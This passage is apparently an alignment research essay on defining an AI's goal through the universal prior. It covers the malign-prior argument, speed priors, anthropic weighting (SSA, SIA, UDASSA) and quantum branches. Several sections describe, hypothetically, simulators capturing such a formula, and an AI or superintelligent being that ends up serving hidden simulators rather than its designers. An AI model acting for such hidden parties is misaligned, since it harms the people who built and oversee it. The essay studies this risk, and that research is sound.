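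Allowing only natural or simple machines, which can presumably imitate each other with short prefixes, would make c and d small, so fewer comparisons would depend on the choice of machine. But the theory was supposed to define simplicity, and this restriction requires an earlier notion of simplicity to select the machine. Perhaps there is an objective notion that any intelligent being would recognize. That is a large assumption, because our sense of simplicity may only reflect how human brains process information.

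The prior also excludes worlds that no program can generate. If ours is one of them, some program will still reproduce the researcher's week, because any finite record has a program that prints it. The pointer would then select someone in a computable substitute for our world. This may be harmless if the AI only uses her opinions, but it is bad if the AI's goal is her welfare.

Some people avoid these questions by treating the weights as a measure of how much they care about each possible world, without claiming that simpler worlds are more likely. This suits a goal better than a theory of evidence, since choosing a goal requires deciding how much different people matter. But it removes the main reason to accept the result in the table. Designers who learned that their formula gave 1,024 times more weight to someone else's simulation would probably conclude they had written the wrong formula.

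None of this shows that the universal prior is worse than its rivals. With any other prior, we would still have to choose between hypotheses that fit the same evidence, and most people do this by an informal sense of plausibility that they can't put into a formula. A formal pointer needs an explicit rule, and weighting hypotheses by length is at least explicit.

### When nobody is exploiting the rule

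Even if no agent tries to influence the outcome, the designers can't count on simplicity to favour the original over a simulation. A simulation that our descendants run for historical research would use the same laws of physics as the original, so the two descriptions would differ only in the location they specify. If the simulation contains only the Earth, finding a particular person inside it takes 33 of the 111 bits that Hutter allows for finding the original person. The simulated person therefore has the shorter description if finding the computer takes fewer than 78 bits.

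An ordinary computer near an ordinary star would probably take more bits than that to locate, because the program has to pick out the star first and then the machine. A conspicuous computer, such as the largest ever built, could have a much shorter address. The simulation may also keep the researcher's typing in a tidy file, which would make the bridge rule shorter. These effects could easily add or remove tens of bits, and nobody knows how to calculate them.

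The simplicity rule works well when the candidates' descriptions differ greatly in length. For example, it gives very little weight to a universe that contains our history only because it contains everything. But if a simulation has a short address, the difference may be smaller than the length of a translator between two reasonable programming languages. The pointer's target then depends on which language the designers chose.

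## Can simulators make the pointer refer to their own copies?

A simulation might have a short address by luck or because somebody arranged it. Christiano raised the second possibility in *Hazards for formal specifications*. If an agent with far more computing power than ours simulates the person a definition describes, the agent can also alter that person's surroundings and so control what the definition returns.

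A simulator can copy the researcher's brain exactly as it is on Monday and interfere only with the rest of her week. When the AI works out how she would answer a new question, the simulated week might include a charming visitor on Tuesday and a forged message from her colleagues on Wednesday. By Friday she sincerely recommends what the simulator wants. If the pointer refers to this copy, the AI in our world does what she recommends.

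### Why agents might try this

Christiano later developed the idea into what people now call the malign universal prior argument. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates it with an invented programming language in which the programmer has to type every character ten times, but which also has a command that runs ordinary code stored as text. The shortest way to write almost any program is to use that command, and such programs would bypass any safety features that ordinary code lacks. A universe with intelligent inhabitants could play the same role as the command. The shortest program that outputs the researcher's record might generate that universe and read off something its inhabitants wrote.

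The argument has four premises:

1. Some very short programs generate universes in which intelligent agents arise.
2. Some of these agents want to influence decisions that people elsewhere make with the universal prior, and they act on this.
3. They can reproduce the data used in such a decision and put them in a place that is cheap to describe.
4. The programs that read those data have more total weight than the programs that lead to the intended humans.

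For the first premise, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life. In the most favourable programming language, its rules take about 6 bytes. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that would lead to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at intervals. The total is 16 bytes, though he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable. The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are the weak part of the estimate and little more than a guess. A pattern of only ten cells can grow forever, but this is a long way from evolving a civilization.

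The second premise is that some simulators would have a motive to try. In the discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano imagines a very old civilization that finds its physics to be extremely simple in one model of computation. It realizes that people elsewhere who reason about the universal prior may give its world a lot of weight, so it uses a tiny part of its resources to influence them. Such civilizations don't have to be common. If only one in a hundred tries, the penalty to the simulators' hypothesis is about 7 bits.

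But nobody can run all the programs in the universal prior, so the people using it would only be reasoning about this civilization, not simulating it. Christiano expects many readers to disagree mainly about whether this gives the civilization a reason to act. He concedes that the argument fails if no agents act merely because someone elsewhere might correctly infer that they would. He thinks the argument is more robust if the people using the prior simulate the early history of some civilizations to check whether they commit to such plans. A commitment would then have an ordinary causal effect on what those people believe.

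nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, has a different doubt. The argument needs a gap between the computing power it takes to use the prior and the smaller amount it takes to understand the prior well enough to control it. A reply to nostalgebraist points out that algorithms for the same problem nearly always differ greatly in efficiency, so such gaps are common. Designers of a formal pointer are badly placed to deny this, because they too are relying on an AI to reason about a definition that it can't compute.

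A formal pointer also gives simulators an unusually strong motive. Xu discusses using the universal prior to construct a utility function that will control the entire future. He expects agents in other universes to care about such an important decision, so he thinks the function would probably represent some simulated universe. Simulators with opposing aims might cancel out each other's influence on a forecast, but with a pointer they would only divide the weight among several sets of copies, none of which is the intended one.

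The third premise led to the longest dispute. In the critic's version of the prior, a machine computes a universe on its work tapes and writes on a separate output tape, which nobody inside the universe can observe. The inhabitants therefore can't tell which events in their world affect the output. If a machine has 80 output instructions with three possible settings each, there are 3^80 combinations, or about 10^38, and the inhabitants have no evidence about which one their machine uses. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine writes a 0.

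Christiano agrees that the inhabitants can't know the output rule, but says they don't need to. The alternative hypothesis has to read a particular device on Earth, such as a camera, and whoever built the camera knew nothing about output rules either. Reading the magnetization of a hard drive on a moving planet takes many extra instructions. A civilization that wants to be read can write the same data in star-sized clumps of matter or in exceptionally energetic photons, and can use many such channels at once. It may have to guess which photon frequency stands for 1, but programs that decode the signal the other way fail to match the record and are ruled out, leaving only those for which it guessed correctly.

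This seems a good reply, because the simplicity rule only compares the programs that succeed. However, Christiano mentions that the civilization's signals may be harder to single out than a camera on the early Earth, because the civilization lives later in history, in a world with much more going on. He thinks this effect is small.

### How agents shorten the address

In the invented example above, the intended description took 900 bits, while one that goes through a computer running every program took 1,410. Agents who choose what to simulate can make the second description much shorter.

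Suppose they have made a list of a billion decisions worth influencing, and the researcher's is one of them. Specifying an item on the list takes 30 bits. Specifying their laws of physics takes 450 bits, finding the place where they write takes 60, and the chance that they make the attempt adds 7. The total is 547 bits, which is 353 fewer than the intended description. The program doesn't have to specify our laws or the researcher's location, because the agents found her by searching.

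The weak point is the length of the list. Christiano says the relevant number of bits is the logarithm of the number of predictions the manipulators want to influence. In this example, their advantage disappears if the list has more than about 2^383 items. A list that long is conceivable, since there could be as many as 2^500 programs of the same length as our laws of physics.

Xu gives some reasons to expect a shorter list. The agents can ignore people whose version of the prior makes the agents' own universe complicated. He guesses that this would leave between one universe in a million and one in a billion. If only one decision in a thousand is important enough to consider, the two restrictions together save the agents 30 to 40 bits.

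The critic's best objection is that a program could make these restrictions without any agents. It could search directly for data that people use in important decisions, and output those data. Such a program would find the researcher's actual record. The critic estimated the bits that each hypothesis needs before it selects a particular decision:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Agents arise | 18 |
| The program has written nothing before they arise | 18 |
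| They guess an output rule correctly | 40 |
| They decide to write data from important decisions | 15 |
| They later use their influence | 5 |
| Total with agents | 96 |
| Direct search without agents | 30 |

On these figures, the direct search is 66 bits shorter. The critic later reduced the 40 bits to 25, which still leaves the direct search 51 bits shorter. Christiano replies that 20 bits for the agents' two decisions means only one civilization in a million would try, which he finds surprisingly low. He also thinks a search for signals that agents deliberately made conspicuous would be simpler than a search for important decisions. The critic guesses that these two searches differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

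These numbers are too uncertain to settle the matter. The critic's range for the direct search alone is 18 to 100 bits, and it covers only where the estimate might land after another hour of thought. Most of the contributions that abramdemski lists in *Malign Prior Arguments*, a page last edited in February 2026, are forum posts, and those discussed here offer estimates rather than proofs.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth adds several requirements that aren't in the table. Life has to evolve fairly early in the simulators' universe, because a pointer to a very late time may be complicated. The simulators also need a great deal of computing power, and may have to coordinate with rivals whom they can't easily reason about. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

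### True beliefs and a captured goal

Simulators could mislead an AI about its own situation, or they could change whom its goal refers to. A defence against one may do nothing about the other, though people often discuss them as one problem.

Much of the debate is about beliefs. A review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* imagines a very intelligent being that wakes in a chalk circle, where seven wizards beg it to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not, for instance, a village milkmaid. A simulation would explain this, since simulators would be most interested in whoever makes the important decisions. The being therefore starts to serve the simulators instead of the wizards.

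David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that Christiano's argument depends little on the universal prior and that a more general argument can replace it. This may be right about beliefs, but the details of the universal prior matter a great deal if the designers have written it into the AI's goal.

Wyeth used to think that believing in simulators wouldn't be a mistake, because if good reasoning leads us to conclude that we are probably in a simulation whose owners will interfere, we should take this seriously too. Wyeth now thinks the universal prior is flawed because it doesn't account for the fact that anything making predictions about our universe must be part of it. Under the prior, it is therefore a surprising coincidence that the observations belong to a decision-maker rather than to a patch of dust or the inside of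 a star. Simulators would explain this coincidence, so the hypothesis that they exist gains weight it may not deserve.

Correcting the AI's beliefs would not correct its goal. Suppose the AI knows for certain that nobody is simulating it and that the researcher is in the next room. Its goal is still a formula that weighs all the programs that output her record by their length, then computes her answer from them. Those lengths are mathematical facts that don't depend on where the AI is. If most of the weight belongs to programs that read what simulators wrote, the formula refers to the simulators' copy. The AI can understand this and know that the researcher would be horrified, yet have no reason to change what it does. Greater intelligence would only help it compute the formula's result more accurately.

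A commenter under Xu's post makes the same distinction. The commenter thinks an agent can avoid much of the problem by using induction only to find out how its actions affect what it values. But something like the universal prior remains in the definition of what the agent values. If that definition relies on inferring facts about a human from the agent's experiences, it seems to be vulnerable again.

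The difference also matters for the argument that evidence eventually overwhelms a bad hypothesis. Another review of Xu's post argues from this that enough data would remove the simulators' influence, at least where the predictions don't affect the world. One reply is that simulators could behave well until they reach an important decision on which nobody will get feedback.

A pointer that depends on the researcher's answer to a new question always involves a decision of this kind. The question is hypothetical, so no later observation will show how she would have answered it. The simulators can reproduce the actual record perfectly and interfere only with the hypothetical week, so they never have to make a false prediction that the designers could check.

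### The cost of finding a simulation

A commenter called dxu objects that a hypothesis with simulators needs an extra step. Two programs could generate the same branching quantum universe. One selects a branch and finds the AI's observations there. The other selects a branch with a spacefaring civilization, finds a particular simulation that the civilization is running, and finds the same observations inside it. The second program needs more instructions, so it has less weight.

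Wei Dai gives a reason to think that specifying a simulated copy could take few extra bits. He compares a real planet with a reconstruction of it that simulators have built in a universe with the same physical laws. Each description consists of the laws, the starting conditions and a pointer to the right place. The reconstruction's description doesn't have to specify the simulators' technology, because that develops from the starting conditions. If the simulators build a trillion full-scale reconstructions and each takes about as many bits to find as the real planet, the reconstructions together get about a trillion times as much weight as the real planet.

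A trillion simulations on one computer may not have the same effect. If the program has to find the computer and then choose a simulation from a numbered list, the choice adds 40 bits, which cancels the advantage of their number. Large numbers of simulations help most when each simulation's address is no longer than the original's. This could be true of planets that the program finds by their coordinates, because the length of a coordinate depends on the size of the universe and not on how many planets somebody has built.

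dxu anticipates the reply that there are more programs leading to simulations. Simulators usually exist much later than the events they simulate, when there are exponentially more branches. Few of these branches will contain a civilization that happens to reproduce the AI's exact observations. How much this reduces the simulators' weight depends on how one counts branches.

Another obstacle, according to dxu, is that simulators who don't know exactly what happened have to guess, and most of the histories that seem plausible to them won't match any real one. An ideal reasoner could notice that no simulation reproduces its observations exactly and conclude that it isn't in one, but real reasoners can't make such fine distinctions. A formal pointer's definition can exclude a simulation that gets a single bit of the record wrong, even if the AI would never have noticed the error. This gives designers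 some protection against descendants who work from incomplete records, but less against a civilization with enough computing power to run every possible version of the week.

### Acting as if there were no simulators

Suppose an alien superintelligence called Mu has strong reasons to simulate our AI, and the AI concludes it is probably in Mu's computer. The AI could still decide to act as if it were outside. If only one of its thousand copies is outside, but that copy affects a million times as much as each of the others, the outside copy matters about a thousand times as much as the rest put together. Acting as if it were outside seems sensible for an AI that already knows what it values.

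An AI that is still learning what humans want has a harder problem. Mu could fill the simulation with beings who look human but have Mu's values, and the AI would learn those values by watching them. One possible reply is that this corrupts only the AIs in Mu's simulations, because the AI in our world can ignore the simulation hypothesis and learn from the real people around it, and Mu can't stop it.

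This reply works if the AI learns from whoever is actually there. But a formal pointer ranges over every world-hypothesis that matches the record, including those that contain Mu. Making it ignore the simulations would require a mathematical condition that separates simulated humans from others, and there is no obvious way to state one. A rule against humans inside computers would not exclude Wei Dai's reconstructed planet, which is made of ordinary matter. Kosoy's causal proposals, QACI's rules about labels and time order, and schemes that weight copies by the AI's influence are all attempts to supply a usable condition.

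Perhaps the AI could instead discourage Mu by resolving never to give in. A commenter under Wyeth's post suggests that simulators will only try to invade a mind that would let itself be influenced. Another objects that, to the AI, a belief planted by simulators is just another belief about the world, and the AI needs beliefs to choose what to do. With a formal pointer, the resolution has to come earlier, from the designers. Simulators have nothing to gain if designers never use a formula that simulators could capture, but once somebody uses one, the AI's resolve can't change whom the formula refers to.

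### Charging for computing time

The speed prior adds the penalty for running time that the universal prior lacks. A program of length ℓ that runs for t steps gets a weight proportional to

2^−(ℓ + log₂ t) = 2^−ℓ / t,

so each doubling of the running time costs as much as one extra bit. Simulators need time to evolve, learn their own physics and study other universes. In the invented example, their 353-bit advantage would disappear if their program took about 10^106 times as long as the intended one.

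But our universe takes a long time to generate too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that computing every particle in it takes 10^100 steps, while computing a simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate only what they need for the researcher's record takes 10^60. The penalty is 332 bits for our universe and 199 for theirs, so penalizing time increases the simulators' advantage by 133 bits.

A strict time limit has the same drawback. One commenter under Wyeth's post prefers to consider only programs below a certain length that finish within a certain time. This method still predicts well, since its total error exceeds that of any efficient predictor within the limits by at most that predictor's description length. Another commenter replies that such a limit will usually exclude our universe, because computing it is so inefficient. The first commenter accepts this because he only wants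 a predictor that works, but designers of a pointer couldn't, because the intended humans live in our universe.

Michael Cohen's work on a different problem shows how hard it is to rely on speed. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen 2019) describes an AI that works with a human operator in a closed room and, given certain assumptions, eventually has no ambition to gain power outside it. Cohen's original design used a prior that favours fast models of the world. Christiano doubted that the model of the room needing the least computation would be a physical one. He also suggested that simulated aliens might turn simple but slow models into fast approximations, and that a time penalty could then reward the aliens for doing so. The published version uses a different prior and depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, which Cohen and his colleagues tested empirically.

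Xu also mentions Evan Hubinger's argument that even very fast programs may be malign. A fast way to solve a problem may be to search for another program and run it. Requiring that second program to be fast too could slow the search, so even with a penalty on total time, an efficient program may contain a wasteful one.

Designers could also try to make their prior hard to predict. Xu suggests letting precise historical data determine which version of the universal prior they use. Simulators then couldn't concentrate on people whose version favours them, and would lose the 20 to 30 bits he attributes to this. Such a choice is consistent with the idea of simplicity. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) reports that, for any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that gives each of them some weight is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code. But Xu's suggestion assumes that simulators can't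 easily reproduce the historical data and can't coordinate with simulators in other universes. It may also leave the designers with a language in which our own physics has a long description.

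## How should duplicated histories and quantum branches be counted?

A single program can generate a universe in which the researcher's week happens many times. All the copies share the same laws, so the bits that specify the laws don't give any copy more weight than another. The pointer needs a further rule to divide the universe's weight among its copies.

Most of the available rules come from anthropic reasoning, which studies what people can infer from existing and having the evidence they do. These rules were mostly devised to work out what to believe, and whether they can also settle whom a formula refers to is a separate question.

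### Three rules for dividing the weight

Let P(h) be the prior weight of a world-hypothesis h, and n(h) the number of copies of the researcher in it.

Under Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer should reason as if she were a random member of a larger group, called her reference class. If the class has N(h) members, each copy's weight is P(h) divided by N(h).

The self-indication assumption (SIA) also gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers. Combined with SSA, it multiplies a hypothesis's weight by N(h), which cancels SSA's division by N(h). Garriga and Vilenkin rely on this cancellation in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007). If humans shared the solar system with a vast number of Jovians, it would be surprising to find oneself human, but SIA favours the theory with Jovians for its larger population, which offsets the surprise.

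UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption") applies the universal prior to an observer's moment of experience instead of to a whole universe. *Summary of UDASSA*, which credits Wei Dai among others for the ideas, suggests that most of our weight comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects an observer in it. This is the earlier count of world plus location, summed over all copies. Here ℓ(h) is the length of the part that generates the world, and ℓ(i) that of the part that finds copy i.

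| Rule | Weight of one copy | Share of each copy within one universe |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | P(h) / N(h) | 1 / n(h) |
| SIA | P(h) | 1 / n(h) |
| UDASSA | 2^−(ℓ(h) + ℓ(i)) | larger for copies with shorter addresses |

SSA and SIA give the same relative weights to copies within one universe, but they can give different weights to the universe as a whole. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a universe contains one researcher (heads) or two (tails). If the reference class includes only copies of the researcher, the probability of heads stays at 1/2 under SSA. Under SIA, the tails universe gets double weight, so the probability of heads falls to 1/3. The same difference arises in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, where a woman wakes once or twice depending on a coin and can't remember an earlier waking. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* notes that SSA gives the "halfer" answer and SIA the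 "thirder" one, and that neither betting arguments nor long-run frequencies clearly settle which is right.

The SSA answer also depends on the reference class. If both universes contain ten billion other people and the class includes them, N(h) is almost the same in each, and SSA gives heads about 1/3 too. A pointer that used SSA would therefore need a definition of "observer", and changing that definition could move weight from one universe to another.

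In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue that the choice of reference class makes no real difference if the class is large enough for the question. In their example, Alice knows she was born in Wales but nothing about the size of any country. If she starts out thinking that every split of the combined population between Wales and the United States is equally likely, her Welsh birth raises the probability that Wales has the larger population from 1/2 to 3/4. They argue that treating her as drawn from the United Kingdom and North America instead changes the formula only because it then describes different proportions. By this standard, a class containing only the researcher's copies is probably too small.

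In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) prefer the narrowest possible class, which includes only observers who believe exactly the same things about themselves and their surroundings. This avoids having to decide whether Neanderthals, for example, belong in it. If a theory allows several possible universes, they weight each one by how many of these observers it contains. But they do not favour one theory over another for predicting more observers, because any theory could then gain credibility by adding a huge population. Philosophers call this the presumptuous philosopher problem.

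This compromise is hard to build into a formal pointer. When every hypothesis is a program, a program that generates one universe could count either as a rival theory or as one possible outcome of a broader theory, and the two readings give different weights.

Carlsmith (2022) defends SIA in *A Stranger Priority?* and thinks we should consider accepting the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. That may be right about belief, but using SIA in a pointer would give more weight to anyone with the resources to run more copies.

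### An original and a thousand duplicates

Suppose a museum rebuilds the researcher's week 1,000 times, centuries after she lived, and gets every detail right, including the random label. Equal counting then reduces the original's share of the weight from 100 percent to 1/1001, or about 0.1 percent.

Under UDASSA, the result depends on how many more bits it takes to locate a duplicate. If each one takes d more bits than the original, the original's share is

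1 / (1 + 1000 × 2^−d).

| Extra bits per duplicate | Original's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 15 | 97% |

Choosing one item from a list of 1,000 takes log₂ 1000, or about 9.97 bits, so ten bits is a natural figure when finding the museum takes as many bits as finding the original. The museum as a whole then has about the same weight as the original, and adding more rooms barely changes this. With a million duplicates, each would take 20 extra bits, and the original would still have about 51 percent of the weight. If the museum were 5 bits easier to find, her share would fall to about 3 percent.

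Adam Elga's 2004 paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* contains a well-known argument for equal counting. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads. In the morning, Al and his duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Let q be the probability that each should assign to being Al.

Now suppose that only one of them wakes: Al if the coin lands heads, the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes should still give heads a probability of 10 percent, because someone was going to wake either way. But he also knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. So

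0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9(1 − q)) = 0.1,

and the only solution is q = 1/2.

UDASSA conflicts with this. If the duplicate's address is 10 bits longer, UDASSA implies that whoever wakes should be 99 percent sure the coin landed heads, even though the chance of heads was 10 percent. This seems a serious objection to UDASSA as a rule for forming beliefs.

Equal counting also leaves an agent open to pressure from anyone who can copy it. In Elga's example, Dr. Evil is safe on the moon when he learns that someone on Earth has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should take seriously the possibility that he is the duplicate, which gives him a reason to surrender.

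### What counts as another copy?

Counting copies equally also requires knowing how many there are, which isn't always obvious. Bostrom's 2006 paper *Quantity of Experience* argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than one. If they had only one, then in a universe large enough to contain every possible experience, torturing somebody would add no suffering, because the same suffering would already exist elsewhere. Bostrom also argues that a computer with unreliable or partly parallel components could produce a fractional number of experiences.

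*The Anthropic Trilemma* asks whether someone who runs redundantly on three processors gets three times as much weight as someone who runs on one. A version of this question arises for a pointer even if its definition doesn't involve experience, since a simulator could triple the number of matches by installing backup hardware.

*Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* considers a simulation on a computer that is two atoms thick. If someone splits the computer into two layers, each one atom thick, both layers keep running the same program. Anyone who counts copies equally has to decide when one copy became two. Weighting copies by description length avoids this problem, at least in some circumstances. The number of copies doubles, but each takes an extra bit to specify, so if the original took L bits, their total weight is 2 × 2^−(L+1) = 2^−L, the same as before.

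The count matters most if the AI's goal is to benefit the copies, since it must then decide whether to spend three times as much on somebody because her computer has two backups.

### Infinitely many copies

Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, wrote that the most favoured cosmological theories of the time implied an infinite world. Such a world could contain infinitely many copies of the researcher. Equal counting would then fail to define any shares, because no equal share makes the total 1. Any share above zero gives an infinite total, and a share of zero gives a total of zero.

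One could instead count the copies in a finite region and track their proportions as the region grows, but the result can depend on how it grows. For example, half of the whole numbers are even if one counts them in the usual order. But if one lists two odd numbers for each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), every number still appears once, and the even ones make up a third of the list. Similarly, if the world contains infinitely many original researchers and infinitely many simulated ones, their proportions may depend on the order in which the pointer searches for them.

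Physicists call this the measure problem. Azhar and colleagues set it aside by assuming a finite universe, though they expect their conclusions to hold once someone solves the problem. A formal pointer needs a solution up front, because its formula must cover hypotheses in which the world is infinite.

UDASSA has an advantage here because it gives longer addresses less weight, which keeps the total finite. Suppose the copies are numbered, and the code for number n uses 2k + 1 bits, where k is the whole-number part of log₂ n. Copy 1 needs one bit, copies 2 and 3 need three bits each, and copies 4 to 7 need five each. Copy 1 therefore gets a weight of 1/2, the next two copies share 1/4, the next four share 1/8, and so on. Even with infinitely many copies, the weights add up to 1.

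But the numbering makes copy 1 count for as much as all the others together, though she has the same mind and is no more real than they are. Suppose 1,000 copies wake in numbered rooms and each uses this code to judge where she is. Each will think she is slightly more likely than not to be in room 1. If they all bet on room 1 at even odds, one will win and 999 will lose.

A pointer that favoured one copy could still be useful if that copy was the intended one, but a different numbering would favour another copy.

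### Quantum branches

Quantum mechanics gives each branch a weight. Suppose a particle detector in the researcher's lab either clicks on Tuesday, with a Born weight of 0.9, or stays silent, with a weight of 0.1. On the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes happen. She reads the result and, on Friday, writes a cautious answer in the branch where the detector clicked and a bold one in the branch where it stayed silent.

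If the pointer counts branches, each answer gets half the weight. But the number of branches depends on how finely one divides them. If the click could happen in nine slightly different ways, each with a Born weight of 0.1, the cautious answer would have nine branches out of ten. Branch counting also disagrees with experiment. Over 1,000 repetitions of the two-branch measurement, it predicts about 500 clicks, while the Born weights correctly predict about 900.

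Description length can recover the Born weights if the program records outcomes with an efficient code. Such a code uses about −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p, which gives 0.15 bits for a click (p = 0.9) and 3.32 bits for silence (p = 0.1). These are averages over long sequences, since a single outcome can't take a fraction of a bit. Weighting each outcome by 2^−length then returns the original probabilities, 2^−0.15 ≈ 0.9 and 2^−3.32 ≈ 0.1. A record of 1,000 measurements takes about 469 bits on average, compared with 1,000 bits if each measurement took one bit.

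This doesn't explain why the Born weights are right, because the code had to use them to assign the lengths. A code that used one bit for each outcome would reproduce branch counting. Weighting branches by the size of the amplitude without squaring it would give 0.75 and 0.25. The squared rule may be simpler, since squared weights keep adding up to 1 as the quantum state changes, while unsquared ones would need constant readjustment.

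Randall (2014) also applies algorithmic probability to quantum mechanics, but relies on Gleason's theorem for the Born rule instead of offering a new proof. The theorem derives the rule from the assumption that an outcome's probability doesn't depend on which other measurements are made alongside it. Randall argues that this assumption is harmless in an algorithmic framework. For a pointer, it is probably enough that the Born weights fit everything we observe, so designers could write them into the definition.

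The timing of the split also matters. Suppose two branches split years before Monday, and the researcher developed different values in each. If she generates her thousand-bit label from a quantum process on Monday, nearly all of the other branch's weight will have a different label, so the pointer will exclude it. But if the label existed before the split, both branches contain it, and the pointer may match two people with different values.

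The label can't distinguish between branches that split after the researcher saved it. On Tuesday, the researcher who hears a click and the one who hears nothing have the same file and the same past up to that morning. On Monday, she would presumably have regarded both as her future self, so it would be odd to call one a copy and the other the intended human. An AI that has to use her answer on Friday must weigh the cautious researcher against the bold one. QACI deliberately uses such later branches to work out how she would have answered a different question.

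### Copies within the branches

The Born weights aren't enough if a branch contains more than one copy. Page (2010), in *Born's Rule Is Insufficient in a Large Universe*, proves this with two identical observers, one at A and one at B, who can each see result 1 or result 2. The quantum state combines two possibilities:

- A sees 1 and B sees 2, with amplitude b₁₂.
- A sees 2 and B sees 1, with amplitude b₂₁.

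An observer would give result 1 a probability of |b₁₂|² if she knew she was at A, and |b₂₁|² if she knew she was at B. She doesn't know where she is, so Page assumes that the right probability is a weighted average of the two, with both weights above zero.

The Born rule calculates a probability from a projection operator, which represents a yes-or-no question about the system. For both results to be possible here, the operator for result 1 has to correspond to one particular combination of the two possibilities. But the universe might be in exactly that state, and the rule would then wrongly make result 1 certain. Whenever one observer sees 1, the other sees 2, so no average over the two places could give result 1 a probability of 1.

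In this example, results 1 and 2 are both certain to happen somewhere. If each result's "probability" is the probability that it happens somewhere, the two add up to 2. *Born Again* (2009) makes the same general point about sums greater than 1.

Page describes three possible replacements. Volume weighting uses the expected number of times an observation occurs. Volume averaging uses the expected fraction of locations where it occurs, and observational averaging uses the expected fraction of all observations that are of that kind. The three can disagree sharply. Suppose the click branch contains one copy of the researcher, the silent branch contains 99, and there are no other observers. Volume weighting compares 0.9 × 1 with 0.1 × 99, so the click gets 8 percent. Observational averaging gives it 90 percent. Volume averaging gives it 8 percent if both branches have 100 locations where a copy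 could be, but 90 percent if the click branch has 100 and the silent branch has 10,000.

This is much the same disagreement as between SIA and SSA. Volume weighting, like SIA, gives more weight to a branch that contains more copies, and observational averaging doesn't. The example doesn't involve infinity, and Page stresses that the ambiguity already exists in large finite universes. The designers could know the complete quantum state and still not know how much weight to give each copy.

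### An explicit assumption about which copy we are

Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, propose making the missing assumption explicit. If a theory T predicts N copies of all our data, they assign probabilities ξ₁, …, ξ_N to our being each copy and call these the xerographic distribution. Srednicki and Hartle (2010), in *The Xerographic Distribution*, point out that even a complete, deterministic theory doesn't determine which copy we are, though it predicts what will happen to every copy.

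They illustrate the need for ξ with a universe that goes through many cycles, each either red or blue. Suppose there are a million cycles and each has a 1 percent chance of containing an observer. One theory makes every cycle red, while another makes only 1,000 of them red. We see red. It is almost certain on both theories that somebody sees red, since even with 1,000 red cycles the chance is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996 percent. Knowing only that somebody sees red therefore hardly helps us choose between the theories. But if we assume that we are equally likely to be any observer in the universe, the probability that we see red is 1 on the first theory and 0.001 on the second. A pointer that only required a world-hypothesis to contain the researcher's record would have the same problem, because nearly any sufficiently large universe would pass.

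Srednicki and Hartle don't think we have to set ξᵢ = 1/N, though it is the obvious choice. They would test T and ξ together against future observations, and test other distributions the same way, including one that gives no weight to copies formed by chance fluctuations. *Are We Typical?* (Hartle and Srednicki, 2007) uses the term "selection fallacy" for calculating as though some process had picked us at random when there is no evidence of one.

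Azhar and colleagues reply with a thought experiment about five clones. Each wakes in a room numbered by order of creation and is also assigned a second number by a random draw. None of the clones can see either number. If they all bet that their room number is 5, exactly one wins, and the same is true if they all bet that their drawn number is 5. The clones therefore have no reason to treat the two bets differently, even though only the second number was assigned at random. Azhar and colleagues also object that a free choice of ξ would protect almost any theory from refutation, since its defenders could always say that we are the rare observers who saw something improbable.

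This is a strong objection to a free choice of ξ in science. It has less force against designers who choose ξ for a pointer, because they aren't using ξ to defend a theory. But the designers also lose the check that Srednicki and Hartle rely on, which is that a distribution can be replaced if it makes bad predictions. No observation could show that a formula had given the wrong copy too much weight.

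### Should rules for belief decide reference?

The main defence of equal weights is that they help observers be right. In an example from Alexander Vilenkin that Azhar and colleagues repeat, everyone at a conference wears a hat, 80 percent of the hats are white, and nobody can see their own. If everybody bets on white, 80 percent win, compared with only about half if they bet at random.

A pointer gets no similar benefit. Suppose the original research team and its 1,000 exact duplicates each build an AI with the same formula. All 1,001 AIs then calculate the same target. If the formula selects one team, one AI serves the team that built it and the other 1,000 serve a team that didn't build them. If the formula weights every team equally, each AI gives its own team about a thousandth of the total weight. Equal weights are fair to the copies, but they don't increase the number of AIs that serve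 the people around them.

There is still a case for making the two sets of weights agree. An AI that counts copies equally will be 99.9 percent sure that it is in one of the museum's reconstructions. If its goal gives the original researcher 51 percent of the weight, it will care most about someone it thinks is almost certainly elsewhere. Depending on what it can affect, it might neglect the people around it. But designers could also remove the mismatch by defining the goal in terms of those people, without using equal weights for either purpose.

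Rules of belief can also be revised, unlike a fixed goal. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) worried that someone would program UDASSA into an AI, which would then be unable to accept that anything uncomputable exists, whatever evidence it saw. He considered the theory flawed but useful as a stepping stone to something more general. People can replace UDASSA when they find a better theory, but an AI whose goal contains it may have no reason to.

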